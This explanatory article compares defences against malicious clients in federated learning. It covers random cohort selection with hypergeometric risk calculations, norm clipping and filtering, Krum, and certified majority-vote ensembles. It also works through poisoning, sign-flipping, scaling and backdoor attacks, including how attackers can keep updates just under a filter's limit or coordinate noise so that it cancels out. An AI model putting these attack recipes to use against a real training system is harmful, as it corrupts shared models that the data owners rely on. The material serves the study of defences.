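# Client selection against malicious clients in federated learning: random, clipping-based and distance-based rules compared

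## Background: training rounds, malicious clients and where selection acts

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model without uploading what their users type, and hospitals can build a common model without pooling patient records. A central server coordinates the devices or organisations taking part, called clients. Each client trains on its own data and sends back only the resulting update, a vector of numbers.

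The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot directly tell whether a client trained properly or made the numbers up. A malicious client can exploit this to damage the shared model. Three simple kinds of rule limit the harm. The server can draw clients at random so that each takes part only occasionally, reject or shrink updates that are too large, or keep only the updates closest to the others. The conference poster *Analysing Defence Mechanisms Against Gradient Attacks in Contrastive Federated Learning* (Ginanjar, 2025) compares all three as forms of client selection, although they act at different moments and use different information.

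### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. It runs in rounds:

1. The server draws a cohort at random. With K clients in all and a selection ratio C, the cohort has m = C × K members, so a ratio of 0.1 among 1,000 clients gives a cohort of 100.
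2. It sends the current model weights to the cohort.
3. Each client in the cohort trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
4. Each returns its new weights or, what amounts to the same thing, the change from the weights it received.
5. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The average in step 5 normally weights each client by its number of examples, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. Because the server cannot see the clients' data, a dishonest client could presumably gain weight by overstating its number of examples. The arithmetic below gives every client the same weight.

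McMahan and colleagues randomly selected only a fraction of the clients for efficiency. Phones upload slowly and take part only while charging on an unmetered connection, and adding clients beyond a certain number brought diminishing returns. The paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates, but only among the practical problems it does not address. Using random selection as a defence therefore gives it a purpose it was not designed for.

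Some papers on attacks and defences treat the update as a gradient, and others treat it as a change in weights. The two are interchangeable if each client takes a single step of gradient descent, because the weight change is the gradient times the negative of the learning rate. They are no longer equivalent when clients take several local steps, but the selection rules work on either vector.

### Why one client can move a plain average anywhere

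In a model with only two weights, five honest clients might return the weight changes (1, 0), (0.9, 0.2), (1.1, -0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0.3). Their mean is (0.96, 0.10). The updates differ a little because the clients hold different data, but all five raise the first weight by about one and change the second only slightly.

A sixth, malicious client can move the average to exactly (-5, 5). For that average, the six updates must sum to (-30, 30). The honest five sum to (4.8, 0.5), so the malicious client sends the difference, (-34.8, 29.5).

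Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. Let the server combine updates V₁ to Vₙ with any fixed non-zero weights λ₁ to λₙ, and let U be any vector at all. If the last client sends

Vₙ = U/λₙ − (λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ

then the honest terms cancel and the result is U. Changing the weights does not help. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but for that it would have to know who the attacker is. "Byzantine", in this literature, is a term from distributed computing for a machine that behaves arbitrarily, and it covers a stalled process or a badly sampled dataset as well as sabotage.

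The proof assumes the attacker knows every honest update, which a real client rarely would, but the attacker hardly needs this knowledge. If the sixth client ignores the others and sends (-30, 30), six times its target of (-5, 5), the average comes to about (-4.2, 5.08). The error is one sixth of the sum of the honest updates, so it shrinks as training converges and those updates get smaller.

### Internal attacks and their aims

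An internal attack comes from a participant in the training. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) counts both clients and the server as possible insiders; outsiders mostly eavesdrop on communication between them. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) also counts users of the finished model as outsiders. Because the server runs the selection rule, the rule cannot protect against a dishonest server, so the internal attacks that matter for selection are those by clients. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server.

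According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a malicious client can replace its update, choose its own loss function, learning rate and number of passes, observe the global model, and coordinate with other participants. In a Sybil attack, which *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) treats as a separate category, one adversary simulates many dummy accounts or uses accounts it has already compromised. All three selection rules work only while the share of malicious clients stays low enough, and an attacker can easily raise that share this way where anyone can enrol.

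Most of these attacks are poisoning attacks, in which the client sends updates, or trains on data, chosen to damage or steer the shared model. An untargeted attack aims to make the model perform badly in general or never converge. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its general performance intact. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels purple cars, or cars with a racing stripe, as birds and gets everything else right. In its experiments with plain averaging, one attacker selected in a single round was enough to bring the joint model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task.

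A client can poison training indirectly, by falsifying its data and then training as instructed, or directly, by writing the harmful update itself. A common way to falsify handwritten digit data is to relabel every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. The server receives a vector in both cases, and a rule that works on updates can use only that vector.

Other insiders want to learn which records another client holds, or even what those records contain. Such a client can train honestly and study the successive models it receives. Its updates are normal, so a test of size or distance cannot detect it. The three rules are therefore mainly a defence against poisoning. The literature does not always separate the two aims. Ginanjar's poster describes gradient-based attacks as either reconstructing private data or compromising the model. *Random Client Selection on Contrastive Federated Learning for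 Tabular Data* (Ginanjar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language, but its experiments contain only a scaling attack, which is poisoning, so good results in them are not evidence about privacy.

### Noise, flipped signs and scaling

Three simple attacks recur in nearly every experiment. In the formulas below, u is the update the client would have sent if it were honest. The first two formulas follow *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks against 17 defences.

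**Random noise.** The client sends a vector z whose coordinates each come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This attack needs no data and no knowledge of the other clients. Suppose two clients sending noise with σ = 10 join the five honest clients above. The noise in the seven-client average then has a standard deviation of about 2.0 in each coordinate, while the honest clients together contribute only 0.69 to the first coordinate. Because the noise has mean zero, it partly cancels over many rounds. It does more harm late in training, when honest updates vary less.

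In a **sign-flipping** attack, the client sends −λu, where λ is a positive number, to push the model in the opposite direction. If f of n clients flip their signs and all honest updates are roughly equal to u, the average update is (n − f − fλ)u/n, which points opposite to u once λ exceeds (n − f)/f. With two malicious clients among seven, this threshold is 2.5, and at λ = 1 the attack only slows training to about 43 per cent of its honest pace.

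In a **scaling** attack, the client sends γu, or γ times a harmful update trained for the purpose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack to keep averaging from diluting the update. They set γ = n/η, where n is the number of participants and η is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the model moves each round. When the server replaces the model with the average of m returned models, γ equals m, the cohort size. The client that sent six times its target to a cohort of six was using this attack. An attacker seldom knows n and η, but it can estimate γ by trial.

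Ginanjar and colleagues use a different version of the attack, in which malicious clients multiply the trained weights, rather than the update, by a factor α of 0.1, 0.5 or 2. If the model's current weights are w and the honest update is u, the change sent to the server is (α − 1)w + αu. For example, if w = (10, 4) and u = (1, 0), the trained weights are (11, 4). With α = 2 the change becomes (12, 4), and with α = 0.1 it becomes (-8.9, -3.6), which pulls the weights strongly towards zero. In this version a factor below one can therefore produce a very large update, and only α = 1 is harmless.

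### An example cohort

The five honest updates and two malicious clients are enough to work through each selection rule by hand. In the crude attack, both malicious clients send (-10, 0), which is the honest update (1, 0) after sign flipping with λ = 10. The plain average of all seven updates is then about (-2.17, 0.07), so the model moves more than two units in the wrong direction. In the hidden attack, both send (0.85, 0).

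| Client | Update | Norm | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Honest 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Honest 3 | (1.1, -0.1) | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Honest 4 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Honest 5 | (1, 0.3) | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Each malicious client, crude attack | (-10, 0) | 10.00 | 10.96 |
| Each malicious client, hidden attack | (0.85, 0) | 0.85 | 0.15 |

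The norm is the ordinary length of the vector. Any sensible test of size or distance will flag the crude attack. The hidden update has an unremarkable norm and lies nearer to the honest mean than three of the five honest updates do. It also does little damage under plain averaging, moving the average from (0.96, 0.10) for the honest clients alone to (0.93, 0.07). It becomes a problem if the attacker can repeat the push in many rounds, or if the server's rule happens to select the malicious update over the honest ones. Researchers have designed attacks specifically to pass distance tests.

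### Before training or after receipt

In each round, the server can select clients before training, when it decides which ones to ask for updates, and again after the updates arrive, when it decides which updates to use.

*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes selection mainly in the earlier sense, where the server chooses a subset of clients and only those receive the model and train. In the uniform draw, the server chooses M of N clients, each with the same probability M/N. More elaborate methods first ask every client for some value, such as its expected training time, and choose on that basis. Németh and colleagues point out that this creates a new weakness, because a malicious client can change its behaviour or its data to look more attractive. With a uniform draw, clients have nothing to falsify, but the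 server also has no way to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

Rules based on size and distance act after the server receives the updates, when it has vectors to compare. Selection at this stage uses more computation and communication than earlier selection, because every client in the cohort has already trained and sent its update. If the server drops an honest client's update, that client's work is wasted. The server must also see each update separately, which is incompatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum.

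| Rule | When it acts | What the server looks at | What happens to an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Before training | Nothing | A client outside the cohort sends none |
| Norm clipping | After receipt | The length of each update | An update above the limit shrinks to it; all count |
| Norm filtering | After receipt | The length of each update | One outside the allowed range drops out |
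| Krum | After receipt | Distances between updates | Only one counts |
| Multi-Krum | After receipt | Distances between updates | Several count, the rest drop out |

Norm clipping is only loosely a form of "selection", because it doesn't exclude any clients. Under a limit of 1, the malicious update (-10, 0) becomes (-1, 0), which still points backwards and enters the average with the same weight as any other update. Norm filtering does exclude clients, and readers can easily confuse the two methods when a paper says only "clipping-based selection".

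Krum, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. That update may be large or small, so Németh and colleagues describe the method inaccurately when they say it chooses the clients with the smallest weight update.

A server can select at both points by drawing a cohort at random and then filtering the updates it returns, and a large deployment that uses a filter will usually do both. The filter then works on updates from the cohort, where the share of malicious clients in an unlucky round can be well above the share in the whole population.

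### Uneven data

A rule that judges updates by size or distance assumes that honest updates resemble one another, but in federated learning they often do not. McMahan and colleagues included differences between clients' data in their definition of the problem. The data on a phone reflect one person's habits and do not represent the population, and some people use their phones far more than others. Let f(w) be the average loss of model w over all the data, and F_k(w) its average loss over client k's data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, F_k would equal f in expectation. Without that assumption, F_k can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f, so a client that honestly reduces its own loss may send an update quite different from the others.

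In the example, an honest client with rare data might send (0.1, 1.2). This update is 1.40 from the mean of the other honest updates, more than nine times as far as the hidden attack. A server that discards the most distant update would exclude this client and keep both attackers. Such a rule is most likely to exclude honest clients whose kind of data the model has been trained on least.

Experimenters usually create uneven data artificially. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, divide a standard image dataset among simulated clients and draw each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Smaller values of its parameter (also written α, but unrelated to the scaling factor above) make the mixes more uneven. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.5. Uneven data is a harder test of a defence than data with the same mix of labels at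 every client.

### Accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures are standard. Accuracy is the fraction of test examples that the final model labels correctly. The damage from an untargeted attack is the fall in accuracy compared with the same training run without an attack.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor's effect because the attacker wants it to stay high. The relevant measure is the attack success rate, which is the proportion of test inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. For example, a model could classify 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary images correctly (92 per cent accuracy) and still give the attacker's label to 850 of 1,000 images with the trigger (an 85 per cent success rate). A model trained without the attack will also give that label to a few such images by mistake, so the two models' rates should be compared.

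## Random selection: how many clients to draw each round

Drawing clients uniformly at random does not change the average share that is malicious. If f of N clients are malicious and the server draws k, the cohort contains k × f/N attackers on average. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a cohort of 10 contains two on average. Over 500 rounds the server receives 5,000 updates, and about 1,000 of them are malicious. That is one in five, the same share as if the server had selected all 100 clients every round.

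When fewer clients are drawn each round, each attacker takes part less often. This helps when an attacker controls very few clients in a very large population. If one client in a million is malicious and each round draws 100, that client has only about a 5 per cent chance of taking part even once in 500 rounds. With 1,000 clients, a selection ratio of 0.1, it would take part in about 50 of those rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant their backdoor under plain averaging.

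The draw also makes the malicious share fluctuate from round to round, and small cohorts fluctuate most. With q = f/N, the standard deviation of the share in a cohort is

√( q(1 − q)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) )

In the example, this is 12 percentage points for a cohort of 10 and 6 points for a cohort of 30. A rule that filters updates or averages them robustly needs honest clients to outnumber attackers in each cohort, so fluctuations in the attackers' share matter more than its average.

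### Counting the attackers in a cohort

The server draws without replacement, so every set of k clients is equally likely, and there are (N choose k) such sets. A cohort with exactly i attackers combines i of the f malicious clients with k − i of the N − f honest ones. The probability of i attackers is therefore

P(i) = (f choose i) × (N − f choose k − i) / (N choose k)

The number of malicious clients in a random cohort follows the hypergeometric distribution. If 10 clients are drawn from 100, of which 20 are malicious, the chance of drawing no attackers is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 9.5 per cent. The full distribution is as follows.

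| Attackers in the cohort of 10 | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.39% |

Random selection on its own is close to worthless as a defence here, because about 90 per cent of rounds include at least one attacker. Under plain averaging, one attacker can move the model anywhere, so about 450 of 500 rounds are open to manipulation.

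A robust rule faces a different risk, which is that attackers will hold a majority of the cohort. This happens in only 0.39 per cent of rounds, but training runs for many rounds. If the server draws a new cohort each round, the chance of at least one malicious majority in 500 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.00393)^500, or about 86 per cent, and the expected number of such rounds is about two. Counting ties, attackers make up at least half the cohort in 2.5 per cent of rounds, or about 13 in 500.

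Larger cohorts move the two risks in opposite directions. The next table keeps the 100 clients, 20 attackers and 500 rounds.

| Cohort size | Rounds with at least one attacker | Rounds with a malicious majority | Chance of at least one such majority in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 5.3% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.39% | 86% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.008% | 4% |
| 30 | 99.97% | 0.00003% | 0.01% |

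Drawing fewer clients each round helps slightly with plain averaging, but not enough to matter. Anyone using a robust rule should draw more clients, and going from 10 to 20 already removes most of the danger.

### How large a cohort a robust rule needs

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) turns this trade-off into a condition on the cohort size. It replaces the plain average in federated averaging with a robust averaging rule that tolerates up to b malicious updates among the k it receives. If a cohort ever contains more than b attackers, they can control the result and the convergence guarantee no longer holds. In the extreme case of a cohort of one, training converges only if the server never draws an attacker. If f of the N clients are malicious, the probability of this over T rounds is (1 − f/N)^T. With 10 per cent malicious clients and 500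 rounds, that is about 10⁻²³.

In the letters used above, their condition is

k ≥ min{ N, ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b/k, f/N) }

- k is the cohort size and N the number of all clients.
- f is the number of malicious clients, or an upper bound on it. The condition requires f/N to be below one half.
- b is the number of attackers per cohort that the averaging rule tolerates. The fraction b/k must lie above f/N and below one half.
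- T is the number of rounds.
- p is the probability with which every one of the T cohorts should stay within the tolerance, for example 0.99.
- D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a share of α is from a share of β.

A standard tail bound shows that the chance of a random cohort's malicious share reaching α is at most exp(−k × D(α, f/N)). Over T rounds, the chance of at least one bad cohort is at most T times this bound. Requiring that product to be at most 1 − p and solving for k gives the condition on k.

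It is awkward to use directly, because k appears on both sides and the server must choose b as well. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive two cohort sizes that depend only on the malicious share, the number of rounds and the confidence. The smaller is enough for training to converge:

k_converge = ⌈ ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, f/N) ⌉ + 2

The brackets mean rounding up. With 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, the logarithm is 12.21 and the divergence is 0.511. Their ratio is 23.9, which rounds up to 24, so the cohort needs 26 clients. Tripling the number of rounds to 1,500 raises this only to 29, because T is inside the logarithm.

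Convergence still leaves an error that more rounds cannot remove. For the best averaging rules it is proportional to b/k, multiplied by a term that grows with the noise in the clients' gradients and with the unevenness of their data. A larger cohort fluctuates less, so the server can set b/k closer to the true malicious share. Earlier work suggests that the error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to f/N, and the larger threshold is enough to reach that order:

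k_best = ⌈ max{ 1/(1/2 − f/N)², 3/(f/N) } × ln(4T/(1 − p)) ⌉ + 2

If either formula gives more than N, the server selects every client. The formulas give the following cohort sizes for 1,000 clients, 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence.

| Malicious share of the population | Enough to converge | Enough for the best error order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
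| 40% | 601 | 1,000 (all) |

The number of clients needed for convergence rises steeply as attackers approach half the population. The number needed for the best error order first falls and then rises as the malicious share grows, because when that share is very small, the server must keep b/k small too. In the federation of 150 clients, the formula for the best order also gives 369, so the server must draw all 150 to get the guarantee. However, "order" ignores constant factors, and a server that draws fewer clients may lose little accuracy in practice.

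The thresholds are also conservative. In the example with 26 clients, Allouah and colleagues set the tolerance b to 11. By the tail bound, the chance of 12 or more attackers in one cohort is 1.4 in 100,000, while the exact hypergeometric figure is about 2 in 100 million. By the exact count, a cohort of 15 has about a 99.7 per cent chance of keeping an honest majority through all 500 rounds. Someone who trusts their upper bound on f can use the exact calculation to choose a smaller cohort, which reduces communication but increases b/k and so weakens the error guarantee. Either way, the bound on f is an assumption that the random draw does not help to check.

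### The test with 150 clients

Allouah and colleagues looked for such a limit experimentally on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained a convolutional network for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and varied the cohort size. They set the tolerance to half the cohort, rounded down. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round.

For this case the convergence formula gives a cohort size of 57, nearly twice the observed limit. The exact count comes closer to that limit. Over 500 rounds, the chance that attackers make up at least half of any cohort is about 43 per cent with cohorts of 20 and 1.3 per cent with cohorts of 30. So the failures occurred roughly where such cohorts become likely, and the formula's 57 includes a wide safety margin.

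The paper presents the result as confirmation of its proof that cohorts below a certain size must fail. But with these values, the proven limit is only about three clients. The figure of 30 was measured with one dataset, one share of malicious clients and one averaging rule, and other set-ups may have different limits.

Random selection only supplied the cohorts, and the defence came from a strong averaging rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing first replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it, and a coordinate-wise trimmed mean then discards the highest and lowest values of every coordinate and averages the rest. The rule stopped protecting against attackers when they outnumbered honest clients in a cohort, although clipping can limit what a malicious majority achieves in one round.

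In further runs with 15 malicious clients, Allouah and colleagues drew the calculated number of clients each round, 26 for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tested four attacks, including sign flipping. When they also raised the number of local training steps from 5 to 35 and reduced the step size correspondingly, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved. More local steps average out some of the gradient noise that can conceal malicious updates. An operator who cannot draw more clients each round can try increasing the number of local steps instead.

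### Clients that choose when to take part

All these calculations assume that the server's draw decides who takes part. In practice, phones lose their connection and satellites pass out of range, so the server receives updates from whichever clients are available. Maric and Abbas (2026) analyse this case in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. In their basic model, each client takes part in a round with the same probability, independently of the others. The cohort size then varies, but for any given size the number of attackers still follows the hypergeometric distribution.

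They call a round exposed if its cohort violates, or comes close to violating, the conditions of the averaging rule. An exposed round does not necessarily damage the model, since the outcome also depends on what the attackers send and how much the honest updates differ. A cohort can also be too small in absolute terms. The usual analysis of Krum requires at least 2f + 3 updates when f of them are malicious, so a cohort of 10 meets this condition only with three or fewer attackers. In the running example, 11 per cent of rounds have more than three attackers, while 0.39 per cent have a malicious majority.

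Drawing fewer clients makes the malicious share more variable, but the risk does not rise steadily as the cohort shrinks. Suppose a round counts as exposed when attackers are at least half the cohort. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a cohort of one is exposed 20 per cent of the time, a cohort of two 36 per cent, and a cohort of three 10 per cent. The figure is highest for two because a single attacker is already half the cohort. Among very small cohorts, an odd size is therefore safer.

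The risk of exposure accumulates over rounds. If each round has a probability P of exposure and rounds are independent, the chance of at least one exposed round among W is 1 − (1 − P)^W, which approaches 1 as W grows. A risk of one in 10,000 per round becomes about 5 per cent over 500 rounds and 63 per cent over 10,000. The suitability of a cohort size therefore depends on the planned length of training, and a service that trains its model indefinitely will eventually draw a bad cohort unless the per-round probability is zero. Maric and Abbas add that rounds are often correlated, for example when the same satellites are visible in several successive rounds, and that the formula may then be wrong.

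An attacker can do better than wait for luck. If malicious clients take part with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, the expected malicious share among participants is approximately

f × p_B / ( f × p_B + (N − f) × p_H )

Suppose again that 20 of 100 clients are attackers, and that the server invites clients uniformly at random. If attackers always respond and honest clients respond half the time, attackers make up a third of the participants on average. If attackers are four times as likely as honest clients to take part, they make up half. An attacker can also stay quiet in busy rounds and send harmful updates only when few other clients are present.

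Maric and Abbas recommend a minimum cohort size, with the server postponing or skipping any round that falls short. They also propose capping the influence of clients that take part much more often than an honest client would. The minimum size deals with chance fluctuations and with attackers who wait for rounds with few clients. It doesn't reduce a raised average share of attackers, because a larger cohort with the same response rates contains the same fraction of them. The cap addresses this raised share, but it can penalise honest clients that have better connections.

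### Attackers who need to meet

Random selection should be most useful against attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such attack, called RING, on federated learning with differential privacy. In this setting, each honest client limits the size of its gradients and adds random noise so that its update reveals little about any single record. The noise also hides malicious updates, but it weakens the backdoor they carry. In RING, malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks ordinary but the noise cancels when the updates are added together, leaving the backdoor.

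The cancellation works only when the same cohort contains at least two attackers. In the main experiments, the server took 30 of 120 clients in a fixed order, so the attackers had a predictable number of partners. In a further test, the server drew the 30 at random each round. An attacker drawn alone sent a poisoned update with normal noise, while two or more attackers formed a RING group. Li and colleagues ran this test without a filter and with each of three backdoor filters (DeepSight, Flame and MESAS), on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover these four settings.

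| Malicious clients among 120 | Rounds with two or more attackers | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (5%) | 49.7% | 21.0–71.6% | 53.8–84.6% |
| 12 (10%) | 84.0% | 81.0–98.3% | 92.1–94.4% |
| 24 (20%) | 99.5% | above 97% | above 97% |

The hypergeometric formula predicts 47, 86 and 99.5 per cent for the second column, so attackers met in the same round about as often as expected by chance. Meeting in half of all rounds was enough for them to plant a backdoor that partly succeeded. Random selection hardly hindered them when 10 per cent of clients were malicious, and did not hinder them at all at 20 per cent.

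Filters did not reliably help either. With six attackers on MNIST, the attack success rate was 37.5 per cent without a filter, 21.0 per cent with MESAS and 71.6 per cent with Flame. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence because the models were poor even without a filter, classifying only about 35 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 86 per cent for MNIST.

Li and colleagues also tried having the server keep only a random fraction of the updates it received. This should break the cancellation, since some of the matching noise terms go missing, but it did so only partly. On MNIST, the attack's success fell slightly as the server dropped more updates, while ordinary accuracy fell more noticeably. An update dropped at random is usually an honest one, so the model loses useful information faster than the attackers lose matching noise terms.

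### Many models and a vote

In the methods described so far, every random cohort updates the same model, so one bad round can undo progress from the others. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) avoids this by keeping the random groups separate throughout training. The server draws many groups of k clients, trains a separate model on each group, and labels each new input by a vote among the models. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose groups include it.

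This makes a proof possible that holds for every attack. Suppose that with honest clients only, a fraction p_y of the models votes for the winning label y, and a fraction p_z for the runner-up z. Now let f of the N clients turn malicious. The fraction of possible groups without any attacker is

r = (N − f choose k) / (N choose k)

which is the same as the chance of an attacker-free cohort in the hypergeometric formula. In the worst case every model in the remaining fraction, 1 − r, switches its vote from y to z. Label y then loses 1 − r and z gains as much, so y still wins if

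p_y − p_z > 2(1 − r)

The largest f that satisfies this inequality is the certified security level of that input. The proof holds however the attackers behave, whether they falsify data, scale updates, coordinate, or use a method not yet known. Cao and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so certifying more attackers would require an assumption about the training method.

In the main experiment, 1,000 clients share the MNIST data and each group has 10 clients. With 20 attackers, r is 0.816, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 36.7 percentage points. A vote of 68 to 32, for example, falls just short. Training a model on every possible group is impractical, since even 100 clients form 17 trillion groups of 10. The server therefore trains 500 models on randomly drawn groups and calculates a statistical lower bound on p_y, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence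 rather than certainty.

Certified accuracy, the measure of success, is the fraction of test inputs that the vote labels correctly and whose certified level covers the assumed number of attackers. It was 88 per cent with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, so the vote labels at least 88 per cent of the test inputs correctly under any attack by up to 20 clients. Accuracies from ordinary attack experiments hold only for the attacks tried. Plain federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is malicious, but without attackers it is more accurate than the vote because its single model learns from all the clients.

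The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as the number of malicious clients grows, reaching zero at 61. Even a unanimous vote of 500 models establishes only that p_y is at least 0.968 at the required confidence. The lead is then at least 0.937, which is enough to tolerate at most 60 attackers. Using unlimited models would raise this limit only to 66, because with 67 attackers more than half of all groups contain at least one. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found a clear gain from increasing the number of models from 100 to 500 and hardly any from 500 to 1,000.

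Smaller groups tolerate more attackers, since fewer groups contain an attacker, but each model then learns from less data. In a second experiment, on recognising the activities of 30 smartphone users, Cao and colleagues trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of users. Certified accuracy fell to zero only at nine malicious users, or 30 per cent. Uneven data lowered certified accuracy, but it was still 83 per cent against 10 attackers with strongly uneven MNIST data.

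This method requires 500 training runs. Each client belongs to five groups on average, and each model in the MNIST experiment trained for 3,000 rounds. The server must then store all 500 models and run every one of them for each prediction. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) lists the storage of many models among the drawbacks of certified defences. These demands may be acceptable to an organisation that runs its predictions in a data centre, but they seem impractical for a phone keyboard.

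A follow-up paper, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), offers a variant in which each client belongs to exactly one group, determined by a hash of its user ID. An attacker can then change at most one vote, so f attackers cannot overturn a lead of more than 2f votes, and the guarantee no longer depends on statistical confidence. With 500 groups and 100 malicious clients among 1,000, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81 per cent. The method also reduces the work of training, and the server can choose the number of rounds so that clients do no more work than they would for a single model.

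Splitting the 1,000 clients into 500 groups leaves an average of two clients, or about 120 training images, per model. Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from so few examples, but a harder task would presumably need larger groups and so tolerate fewer attackers. The vote is protected because each attacker reaches only a small number of models. The gain has little to do with randomness, since the assignment by hash is permanent.

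*CARVY-FL* (2026) continues in this direction with client anticlustering, which forms groups that are internally varied and similar to one another. It keeps the disjoint groups and the majority vote. Its certified accuracy again depends on the vote margin between the two leading labels when all clients are honest, so the vote can withstand more attackers when the honest models agree more often.

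## Clipping-based selection: limiting the size of updates

Under plain averaging, one attacker can move the model anywhere because nothing limits the length of its update. Limiting the length prevents this and takes little computation, since the server calculates one norm per update. The server does not need to know who the attackers are.

Norm clipping with a limit M replaces each update u by

clip(u) = min(1, M/‖u‖) × u

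where ‖u‖ is the norm of u, so only updates longer than M change. Norm filtering keeps u unchanged if

L ≤ ‖u‖ ≤ M

and discards it otherwise. Often L is zero, so that only long updates drop out.

In the crude attack on the example cohort, the median of the seven norms is 1.044. If the server clips at the median, each malicious update (-10, 0) becomes (-1.044, 0), one honest update shrinks slightly, and the average is (0.38, 0.07). The model moves in the right direction, but only about 40 per cent as far as it would with honest clients alone. If the server instead discards every update longer than twice the median, it removes both malicious updates, and the average equals that of the honest updates, (0.96, 0.10).

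Filtering does better here only because the attackers didn't keep their updates under the filter's limit of 2.09. If they know the rule and send (-2.08, 0), both of their updates pass and the average falls to (0.09, 0.07).

| Rule | Crude attack | Attack just under the filter's limit | Hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (-2.17, 0.07) | (0.09, 0.07) | (0.93, 0.07) |
| Clipping at the median | (0.38, 0.07) | (0.38, 0.07) | (0.87, 0.07) |
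| Filtering at twice the median | (0.96, 0.10) | (0.09, 0.07) | (0.93, 0.07) |

The hidden attack gets past both rules. Clipping makes the result slightly worse because the malicious updates lower the median to 0.92, so the server shortens three honest updates and leaves the malicious ones unchanged.

With a clipping limit of M, f attackers in a cohort of k can contribute at most f × M/k to the average. Whether they can reverse the average depends on how well the honest updates agree. Let r be the length of the average of the clipped honest updates, divided by M. Attackers can cancel the honest updates once they make up r/(1 + r) of the cohort, and can reverse the average with any larger share. If the honest updates all have length M and the same direction, r is 1 and the attackers need half the cohort to cancel them. If the honest updates point in many directions and their average has length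 M/5, the attackers need one sixth.

### Setting the limit

The simplest choice is to keep M fixed throughout training. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, tried fixed limits of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 on MNIST with 15 clients, three or four of them malicious. In every run, they applied a robust averaging rule after clipping. With strongly uneven data, 2 was the best of the four limits when there were three attackers, but accuracy at that limit fell below 50 per cent with four attackers. When each honest client held only one or two kinds of digit, honest gradients were longer, so 20 worked better than 2, which gave 25 per cent accuracy even with three attackers. In a similar test, a limit of 2 worked against sign flipping but failed completely against clients that trained on falsified labels.

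An operator cannot check these conditions in advance, since the server sees neither the clients' data nor the attackers' plans. Allouah and colleagues also prove that no fixed limit preserves the usual guarantee for a robust averaging rule, which bounds the rule's error by a multiple of the spread among honest updates. For example, if all honest clients send the same update of length 10, the spread is zero and the rule must return that update exactly, but with a fixed limit of 1 it returns an update of length 1.

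A limit based on the cohort's own norms, such as their median or a multiple of it, at least adjusts to changes in scale. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the median this way in SignGuard, the method presented in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*. They set a strict upper bound and a loose lower bound on the norm, reasoning that a very long update is malicious while a very short one does little harm. With example bounds of 0.1 and 2 times the median, the filter would accept norms between 0.10 and 2.09 in the crude attack. A second filter compares the proportions of positive, negative and zero coordinates in each update, because an attack of ordinary length can still change many signs. The server keeps the updates that pass both filters and clips them at the median norm.

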